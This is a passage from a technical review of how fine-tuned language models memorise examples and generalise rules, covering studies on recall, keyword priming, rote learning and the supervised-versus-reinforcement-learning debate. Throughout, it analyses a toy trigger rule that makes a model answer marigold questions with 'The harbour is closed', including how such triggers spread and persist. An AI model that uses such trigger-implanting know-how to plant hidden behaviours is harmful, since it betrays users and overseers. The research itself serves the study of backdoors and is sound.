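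Recall took more exposures. Orhan tested it by giving the models the first half of a sentence and letting them complete it with their most probable tokens. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure. After two, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well but were near chance on random words and random characters. After three, most models recalled ordinary sentences almost perfectly, and the best ones did well on random text too. Orhan used about 20,000 runs to find the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, so memorisation may well be slower in a typical fine-tuning run.

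Further training quickly weakened these memories. Orhan showed the sentences three times to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then trained it on news text. Recall dropped steeply over about ten updates, and for random text it fell to chance. Recall of ordinary sentences then declined more gradually and was still above chance after 100,000 updates. The model retained its ability to recognise the sentences much better than its ability to recall them.

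The German trigger rule in Pythia faded over thousands of steps, but this does not by itself show that rules last longer than memories of single examples, because the test for memorised examples is more demanding. If a model's top guess is right for 99 per cent of tokens, it will reproduce 15 tokens in a row about 86 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, that falls to 21 per cent. Switching to German takes only one decision, so the same loss of accuracy per token would affect it much less.

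### Verbatim recall rises before performance peaks

Orhan trained models on isolated sentences. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, measured verbatim recall in more ordinary fine-tuning. They trained eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples of tasks such as summarising news and answering questions, for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly.

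Verbatim recall rose most in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best loss on held-out data or their best task score. A developer who stops training when held-out performance peaks will therefore already have a model that can recite some of its training data. Without countermeasures, Pythia 2.8B could recite a passage from 12 per cent of its training examples, Pythia 12B from 22 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 26 per cent.

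Slack and Al Moubayed scored partial recall by counting how many sequences of four, five and six tokens from the true continuation appeared in the model's output, in any order. Examples that the model would recite after the next epoch usually scored higher than those it never recited, so the score gave an early warning of memorisation. Stopping training when the average score passed 20 per cent cut verbatim recall to 5 per cent in Pythia 2.8B and 12 per cent in Llama 3 70B, but left task performance about 7 to 8 points below its best. Adding a loss penalty for excessive confidence in these sequences cut recall further, to 4 and 7 per cent respectively, and lowered task performance by about 5 points.

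Some of this recall may come from patterns that many examples share. Slack and Al Moubayed suggest that repetitive wording explains why medical text, questions and lists of names were among the categories with the most recall. If a model recites a stock phrase that appears in hundreds of examples, the recall is verbatim, but it is hardly memorisation in Feldman's sense.

Two other experiments compare examples inside and outside the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents and asked for the last 50 tokens of each. The models learned to recite these documents but almost never completed similar documents they had not seen, so general knowledge of the style was not enough. *ALIAS* (2026) makes a similar comparison for writing formal specifications of software systems. It divided the test tasks into two halves and trained one copy of Gemma 4 31B on each half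 for three epochs. Training on a task raised the pass rate by 8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 13). The unseen tasks were of the same kind as the seen ones, so the 8 points measure memorisation beyond what the model learned about the task in general.

### A surprising word spreads to other prompts

A memorised example can also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords. The keywords were three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods, with 110 texts per keyword. The texts ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories to scrambled words. One text linked hurricanes with joy and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

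Each text had its own training run. While a model was learning an ordinary task from batches of eight examples, the researchers replaced one example in each batch with the text, for 20 consecutive batches of instruction data or 40 of Wikipedia articles. They then measured how the probability of the keyword had changed. For a keyword $k$ and the text $c$ that leads up to it, the memorisation score is

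$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}.$$

The priming score applies the same ratio to other openings $T_j$ on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and averages over them:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}\right].$$

Unlike Feldman's memorisation score, both of these scores are ratios, so they can be large even when the keyword is still rare. For example, a rise from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent gives a score of 1,000.

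After training on the hurricane text, the model began to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Of eight measures taken before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in its text best predicted this priming. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 spread to the other openings, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and also among texts with the same keyword. Those texts share the same test openings and therefore the same starting probabilities, so the pattern is not just a result of dividing by a small starting probability.

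Three exposures were enough for the relationship between surprise and priming to show, even when the text appeared in only one batch out of every 20. Priming affected openings about a different theme much less, such as openings about jobs after a text about colours. The relationship between surprise and priming was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

The initial likelihood gradient can't explain the threshold, because it is nearly the same for all improbable words. But the least likely words start with lower probabilities, so training has to change the weights more in total before the model learns them. If these larger changes caused the threshold, priming should grow as memorisation does. Sun and colleagues found that the two grew together over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

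One of the two ways they found to reduce priming is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the keyword. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a longer sentence that first calls them a bright red-orange, which makes "vermilion" less surprising. For 48 of the texts that had primed most, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the text. Any rewriting might be expected to lower the score somewhat, because these texts were the most extreme, but plain rewrites reduced priming less.

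The other remedy is to reset the 8 per cent of weights that changed most, after training, and keep all the other changes. In PaLM 2 the priming score fell by a median of 96 per cent, the memorisation score stayed largely intact, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results in Gemma and Llama were similar. Resetting only 4 per cent had little effect.

The harbour reply is a surprising text of this kind, because "harbour" almost certainly has a probability below 0.001 near the start of an answer about marigolds. These results therefore suggest that the word could spread to answers to other questions about flowers. The comparison is loose, because Sun and colleagues trained on one text at a time with nothing to oppose it, whereas a model learns a trigger rule from many prompts, often with contrast examples. They also tried inserting two texts with different themes, and each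 primed the model as much as it had alone, but they did not try fifty texts that agree.

Neither remedy is easy to apply here. Adding text that leads up to "The harbour is closed." would change the fixed reply. Resetting the largest weight changes might preserve the reply on the training prompts and remove it everywhere else, turning the rule into a lookup table. Anyone trying this should therefore measure the trigger rate as well as leakage.

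### Facts learned by rote and used in new phrasings

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that later training can make the contents of the lookup table useful beyond the exact prompts in it. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They first trained a model for 20 epochs on strings like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a new token with no meaning. Since the pairings were arbitrary, the model had to memorise them.

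The researchers then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 50 of the pairs for each relation, using one ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average probability of the right answer to that question rose from 0.18 to 0.79 for the other pairs, which had appeared only with the meaningless token. Accuracy on ten new phrasings rose from 36 to 76 per cent. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Seven other models improved in the same way.

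For the author relation, the model could generalise from a single pair with a single question. After ten epochs of rote learning and then eight epochs on that pair, it answered the same question correctly for all the pairs and answered new phrasings of it correctly 75 per cent of the time. When the second stage used 50 pairs, more rote learning raised accuracy on new phrasings from 35 per cent after three epochs to 89 per cent after six and 98 per cent after twenty.

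Wu and colleagues propose that the model reinterprets the meaningless token as the relation in the question. The token's internal representation became more similar to those of related questions, with cosine similarity for new phrasings rising from 0.58 to 0.71, while its similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50. When they left out the token and had the model memorise only the pairs of names, the model did not generalise from the later questions. Because all the pairs shared the token, learning its meaning once would be enough for the model to use every pair it had memorised.

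The model had still seen every answer during rote learning, and it could not name the mother of a person who was in none of the pairs. In the marigold case, a model might likewise store fifty prompts with their replies and later give the harbour reply to rewordings of them. A test for a rule therefore needs new questions containing "marigold", not just rewordings of the training prompts.

### Rules and memories in the same run

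A model can memorise an example in two or three exposures and still learn a shared rule sooner, so these results are compatible with the calculation in which a shared reply was learned faster than a table of arbitrary ones. In that calculation, the private features were no stronger than the trigger, and an arbitrary reply needed 22 steps to pass 50 per cent. If the private features are 4.5 times as strong, an arbitrary reply reaches 7 per cent after one exposure and 83 per cent after two, while a shared reply reaches 99 per cent on the training prompts after one. In the experiments with random words and invented names, the examples shared no rule that would predict their content, so the models could only memorise them.

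Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, tested rule learning and memorisation on the same examples. They trained small transformers from scratch to compare two strings of five letters and write out a table of 36 scores. A fixed procedure determines every score from the letters and the neighbouring scores, so the model can learn it as a rule. After each table, they added four random binary digits, chosen once for each example. No rule predicts these digits, so a model that hasn't memorised the example would get all four right only about one time in 16.

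With little training data, the models learned the tables and the random digits at about the same pace, and they could not produce correct tables for new strings. With more data, they learned the 36 scores before the four digits. Early in training, the results roughly followed

$$A_{\text{seen}} \approx A_{\text{new}} + A_{\text{random}},$$

where the terms are accuracy on tables from the training set, on new tables and on the random digits. This is what we would expect if the rule and memorisation each accounted for part of the training performance. The relation held only near the start, since accuracy on the digits went on rising after the models had mastered the tables.

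Memorisation and generalisation overlap in a similar way in fine-tuned language models. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested commercial fine-tuning services on new facts. Memorisation was already strong after 10 epochs, but performance on generalisation questions improved until epoch 30. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o-mini answered altered logic puzzles more consistently as its memorisation score rose. The balance also varies between examples. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) reports that models solved some training problems correctly before they memorised the solution provided, and solved others only by memorising. Small changes to the prompt harmed answers to the second group much more.

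For a trigger rule, the direct test is to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same fifty marigold prompts, with the same contrast examples, data order and learning rate. The first copy's training data pairs every marigold prompt with the harbour reply. The second copy's data pairs each one with a different sentence, assigned at random from fifty that are each as long and as improbable as the harbour reply. Every few steps, we would count how many training prompts get the reply they were paired with, and how many new marigold prompts get any of the trained replies.

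If the shared reply speeds up learning, the first copy should fit its training prompts sooner, and the rate at which it gives that reply to new prompts should rise almost as fast. If the model only stores examples, both copies should still give ordinary answers to new prompts. The second copy would also learn more slowly because fifty sentences contain more to learn than one, so scoring only the first word that departs from an ordinary answer would be fairer.

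No published fine-tuning study seems to make exactly this comparison, but several include parts of it. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) compares models fine-tuned on random answers with models fine-tuned on true ones. The two groups gave mostly the same replies to unrelated questions, as we would expect from a lookup table. However, the study did not include models fine-tuned on a shared reply, and unrelated questions are a weaker test than new questions of the same kind as the training ones.

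In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied how strongly training rewards confidence and measured accuracy on seen and unseen questions. They put 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and held out 950. As they increased the reward for confidence, accuracy on the seen questions rose in all six models and on all five benchmarks, while accuracy on the unseen questions stayed about the same. Memorisation can therefore increase without visibly changing accuracy on unseen questions, and a test that uses only seen or only unseen questions would miss this.

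The version with arbitrary answers has a closer parallel in image models. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly learned the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones. Separately trained models that had learned the same rule should agree on new prompts too, so repeating the marigold test with several random seeds would be another way to distinguish rule learning from memorisation.

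The same study found that networks needed fewer exposures to each image when the dataset was larger, whereas So and colleagues found that larger datasets slowed down memorisation of the random digits. Both can be true because the first study counted exposures per image, while So and colleagues counted training updates. For example, with batches of ten, 200 updates on 100 examples give 20 exposures to each, while 1,000 updates on 1,000 examples give 10.

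Random digits like theirs would also allow a simpler marigold test that needs only one model. Every reply would be "The harbour is closed." followed by a digit from 0 to 9, chosen at random for each prompt. How often the model gives the sentence on new marigold prompts would measure how well it has learned the rule. How often it gives the correct digit on training prompts would measure memorisation, with 10 per cent expected by chance. The model should learn the sentence first, since all the replies share it. Orhan's results suggest that it could then learn the digits within a few epochs.

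## Comparisons of training methods: does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

The experiments so far suggest that a model can both learn a rule and memorise individual examples in the same run of supervised fine-tuning. Many researchers believe instead that supervised fine-tuning mostly memorises and only reinforcement learning generalises. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a program or a person gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This requires a way to score replies, but no example replies to copy.

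### A card game and a walk through New York

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. In one task, a card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. The rule in the training prompt was that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test prompt, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of them.

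In the navigation task, the model followed directions along a city route. During training it chose among compass directions such as "north" and "southwest", but in the test the prompt listed only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

All runs started from the same model, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues then trained it further with one method or the other, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives the share of hands solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rule.

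| Task | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, image | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

They also changed the images and kept the rules. When the model was trained on black suits and tested on red ones, its score rose from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7 with supervised fine-tuning. When it was trained on routes in New York and tested on routes around the world, its score rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1 with supervised fine-tuning. The worldwide set has only 18 routes, so the gain from reinforcement learning is large, from 3 routes to 14, but the loss from supervised fine-tuning is a single route.

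This is a strong case against supervised fine-tuning. The prompt states the new rule, so the model only has to read it. The starting model could already do this to some extent. Further supervised fine-tuning removed that ability, while reinforcement learning from the same starting model improved it. Chu and colleagues also tried more varied training data, with mistakes and a checker's comments in the prompts, but performance under the changed rule still fell. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning itself causes the memorisation, not the data.

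However, that last experiment varied the attempts in the prompts and kept the rule the same. The scores also don't measure memorisation directly. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model can score low under a changed rule for other reasons.

One of the failures they print suggests such a cause. The directions were to turn right to face northwest, and the model answered "northwest", although the prompt offered only left and right. Its answer was the correct direction in the old vocabulary. The routes in their printed examples all begin with a turn, and a route ends after two failed attempts. A model that kept using compass directions would therefore score almost nothing, however well it could follow the route.

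In the card task, the printed prompt for the changed rule gives the new values in one line and the old value of 10 in another. If the real test prompts were the same, the model had to ignore a leftover instruction. The gain from reinforcement learning was small and depended on how often a checker could reject an answer and let the model try again. It was 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten.

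### Changing the instruction during training

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training examples for Sokoban were 3,981 positions on a 6-by-6 grid with one box, each paired with the correct move (up, down, left or right). The test prompt renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

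At first, Lin and colleagues got the same result as Chu and colleagues. Success with the renamed moves usually rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero as training continued. To find out why, Lin's team kept the prompt with numbered moves but scored the replies by the old names. Scored this way, the models solved almost as many puzzles as with the original prompt. They could still solve the puzzles but answered with the old names instead of the new ones.

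Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed prompt. Because the instruction never changed during training, the models learned to map positions directly to the old names and ignored the instruction. To fix this, they gave each training example its own four random words for the moves and stated in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried adding worked reasoning before each answer. The table gives success rates for Qwen and Llama, in that order.

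| Training | Original names | Moves numbered 1–4 | Moves numbered, old names scored as right | Original names, 10-by-10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98%, 92% | 0%, 0% | 93%, 90% | 64%, 53% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91%, 91% | 89%, 91% | 0%, 0% | 53%, 47% |
| Worked reasoning | 100%, 99% | 80%, 43% | 3%, 32% | 53%, 60% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100%, 99% | 98%, 95% | 0%, 0% | 74%, 67% |
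| Reinforcement learning | 90%, 43% | 69%, 28% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 18% |

Training on varied prompts used the same loss and the same kind of answers as before, yet it raised success with numbered moves from zero to about 90 per cent. So the likelihood loss does not by itself prevent a model from following a changed instruction.

In the card game, Lin and colleagues separated two difficulties that Chu and colleagues had combined. If face cards count as 5 or 7, the instruction is new but the numbers are familiar. If they count as 11, 12 and 13, as in the original test, the model also has to calculate with numbers that were absent from its training. Training on varied prompts, with answers but no worked reasoning, raised success in the first case to between 64 and 72 per cent. In the second case, Qwen still solved only 7 per cent and Llama 6 per cent. Training with worked reasoning raised both models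 to 86 per cent, and adding varied prompts raised them to 89. Reinforcement learning reached 80 per cent with Qwen and 76 with Llama.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing than the comparison between prompts. Reinforcement learning did badly with Llama on Sokoban even under the original names, so it is a weak baseline there. It also contributed to the supervised results, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. On hands of five cards, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37 per cent) than with any supervised method.

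### Longer training and more solutions

Two later replies examine whether training on mathematics improves a model's performance in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions (a different Ren wrote the thesis on learning dynamics). After one epoch they saw the familiar pattern of much better mathematics scores, little or no gain in other subjects, and worse results on some tests.

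They then trained for eight epochs. On many tests outside mathematics, performance first dipped, then recovered and passed the original model's. Accuracy rose from 44 to 63 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 38 to 55 per cent on programming problems. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise. But a model called InternLM2.5-20B ended up worse at following instructions than it was before training.

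The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning and kept only the final explanation, the science score reached 48 per cent. Training on lower-quality solutions from another dataset reduced it to 38 per cent, below the original model's score. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised it to 53 per cent, so the model probably transferred some general methods, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed attempt. Weaker models gained little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning.

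These experiments varied supervised fine-tuning without comparing it to reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* and argue that earlier comparisons gave them unequal amounts of data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while a typical supervised dataset has one solution per problem.

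The measure of generalisation was the average score on twelve tests of general reasoning. The original model scored 33.8, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave 34.9 when a larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the solutions, and 38.7 when the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote them.

Hou and colleagues then matched the number of correct solutions for each problem to the number produced during reinforcement learning, about 39,600 in all. With this data, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly below reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,600 incorrect attempts, so that the total number of attempts also matched, it scored 43.7. They suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. Training on a mixture with 10 per cent of its data from the larger model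 gave a score of 44.4.

They describe this last result as better than reinforcement learning, but the lead is only 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from a tie. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.42 and 0.43, so the standard error of the difference is 0.60, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

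The source of the solutions still mattered at full scale, where training on data from the larger model alone gave only 36.7. The best supervised runs were in effect mostly imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Part of the gap in the smaller datasets may come from how the model formats its answers rather than from its reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, guessing should score about 10 per cent, but the model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 per cent. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required format. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between this model and the one trained by reinforcement learning.

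Hou and colleagues sorted the training solutions by method to explain why more solutions help. They found that a few methods were common and many were rare, and that larger datasets included more of the rare ones. When they trained only on solutions that used the common methods, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40.

They also prove a theorem about a one-layer network in which each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method. The likelihood loss is lowest when the model uses each method as often as the training solutions do, while the reward counts every correct answer equally. Reinforcement learning therefore learns all the methods. On new questions that need a particular method, supervised fine-tuning has an error of order $K^{-3}$ if that method's share of the training solutions is at least $1/\log K$, but is right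 at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less. For $K = 100$, these shares are about 22 per cent and 1 per cent, and the theorem does not cover shares between them. The theorem applies to a single training step in a network that already links each method to its answer, so it illustrates the explanation more than it confirms it for large models.

Two studies found opposite effects of repeating training examples. Ren and colleagues got 60 per cent on the science questions from eight passes over 2,500 examples and 47 per cent from one pass over 20,000, with 640 training steps and the same batch size in both cases. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of solutions, for the same amount of computation, lowered the general reasoning score. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that long solutions take several passes to learn, whereas extra attempts at the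 same problem already provide some repetition.

### Which results still stand

All three replies find that the data largely determine whether supervised fine-tuning generalises, and none finds that the likelihood loss prevents it from doing so. This contradicts Chu and colleagues' conclusion about the nature of the method.

Lin and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that a model trained on bare answers under one fixed instruction can lose the ability to follow a different one. They saw this in both models on Sokoban, and in Llama on the card game. On the original card test, the model needed worked reasoning as well as varied prompts to keep this ability. Reinforcement learning kept more of it without any variation in the instruction, which is a practical advantage.

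All three replies used text, so the results with images also stand. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers also still disagree about text models. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes varied prompts among the remedies for overfitting, but still counts limited generalisation among the intrinsic weaknesses of standard supervised fine-tuning.

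### The same behaviour as success and as failure

A model succeeds at learning a trigger rule if it applies a trained link to new prompts. The same behaviour can fail the tests with changed rules, because there the model must drop a trained link when the prompt requires it.

Suppose every marigold prompt in training begins with the instruction "If the question mentions marigolds, reply: The harbour is closed." We then test the model on a new question about marigolds, with the reply in the instruction changed to "The bridge is open." A model that still replies "The harbour is closed." has applied the trained rule to a new prompt, so its reply counts towards the trigger rate, but it has failed to generalise by the standard of Chu and colleagues.

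In Sokoban, the supervised model learned something general about pushing boxes but tied it to four fixed words, so its failure under a changed instruction is not evidence of a lookup table. After supervised training on bare answers for small grids, Qwen solved 64 per cent of the puzzles on a 10-by-10 grid, where no position could match one from training. A model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 34 per cent.

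The evidence from the card game is less clear. When face cards count as 10, there are only 715 possible sets of four values, and the training set of Lin and colleagues had 10,000 examples. Most hands in an ordinary test will therefore have appeared in training, unless the experimenters keep the training and test hands separate, and a model could do well by storing one equation for each set. With bare answers, both models solved 2 per cent of hands that included a number from 14 to 19 and at most 1 per cent of five-card hands. A model that had only stored equations would fail in this way, but so would one that had learned some arithmetic and couldn't extend it. The models may have memorised in these runs, but the test with changed face cards can't establish that they did.

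Lin and colleagues' scoring by the old names shows that the instruction was not the trigger, even though it appeared in every training example. If it had been, changing it should have switched the trained behaviour off, and the models should have gone back to reading the prompt. Instead, they kept using the old names at least about 90 per cent as successfully as the ordinary scores would suggest, which looks more like leakage.

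Lin and colleagues say that the models ignored the fixed instruction. The comparison with leakage is an interpretation, but the gradient calculation supports it. Besides the list of moves, the training prompts all share the description of the puzzle, the layout of the grid and the required format. If there are ten such features of equal strength, including the list, and training raises the score for the old names from −7 to +7, the score without the list is still 5.6, and the model uses the old names 99.6 per cent of the time. Varied prompts prevent this in the same way as contrast examples, by making the old names wrong in most of the training set.

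The rest of the prompt could still be a trigger, since the changed prompts kept the puzzle description and the format. Rewriting those parts while keeping the list of moves would test this. The account also doesn't fit the card game, where Qwen had not simply kept the trained rule. It followed the new values about a quarter of the time and almost never gave an answer that was correct under the old ones.

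Reinforcement learning would have a different problem with the marigold rule, because the model would at first rarely produce the reply that is rewarded. If the reward is 1 for the trained reply and 0 for anything else, the expected reward equals the probability $p$ of that reply, and its derivative with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$. At the toy model's starting probability of 0.00091, this derivative is about 1,100 times smaller than that of the log-likelihood. Eight attempts at each of fifty prompts over three epochs make 1,200 attempts. If the harbour reply starts at a probability of one in a billion, almost certainly none of them would receive a reward.

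Chu and colleagues had a similar problem in the card game. When they applied reinforcement learning to the original model without supervised fine-tuning first, every run failed because the model's rambling replies produced no useful reward signal. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes does, which may help preserve the model's habit of reading instructions. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a reply the model would never have produced, which is the harder part of learning an arbitrary trigger rule.
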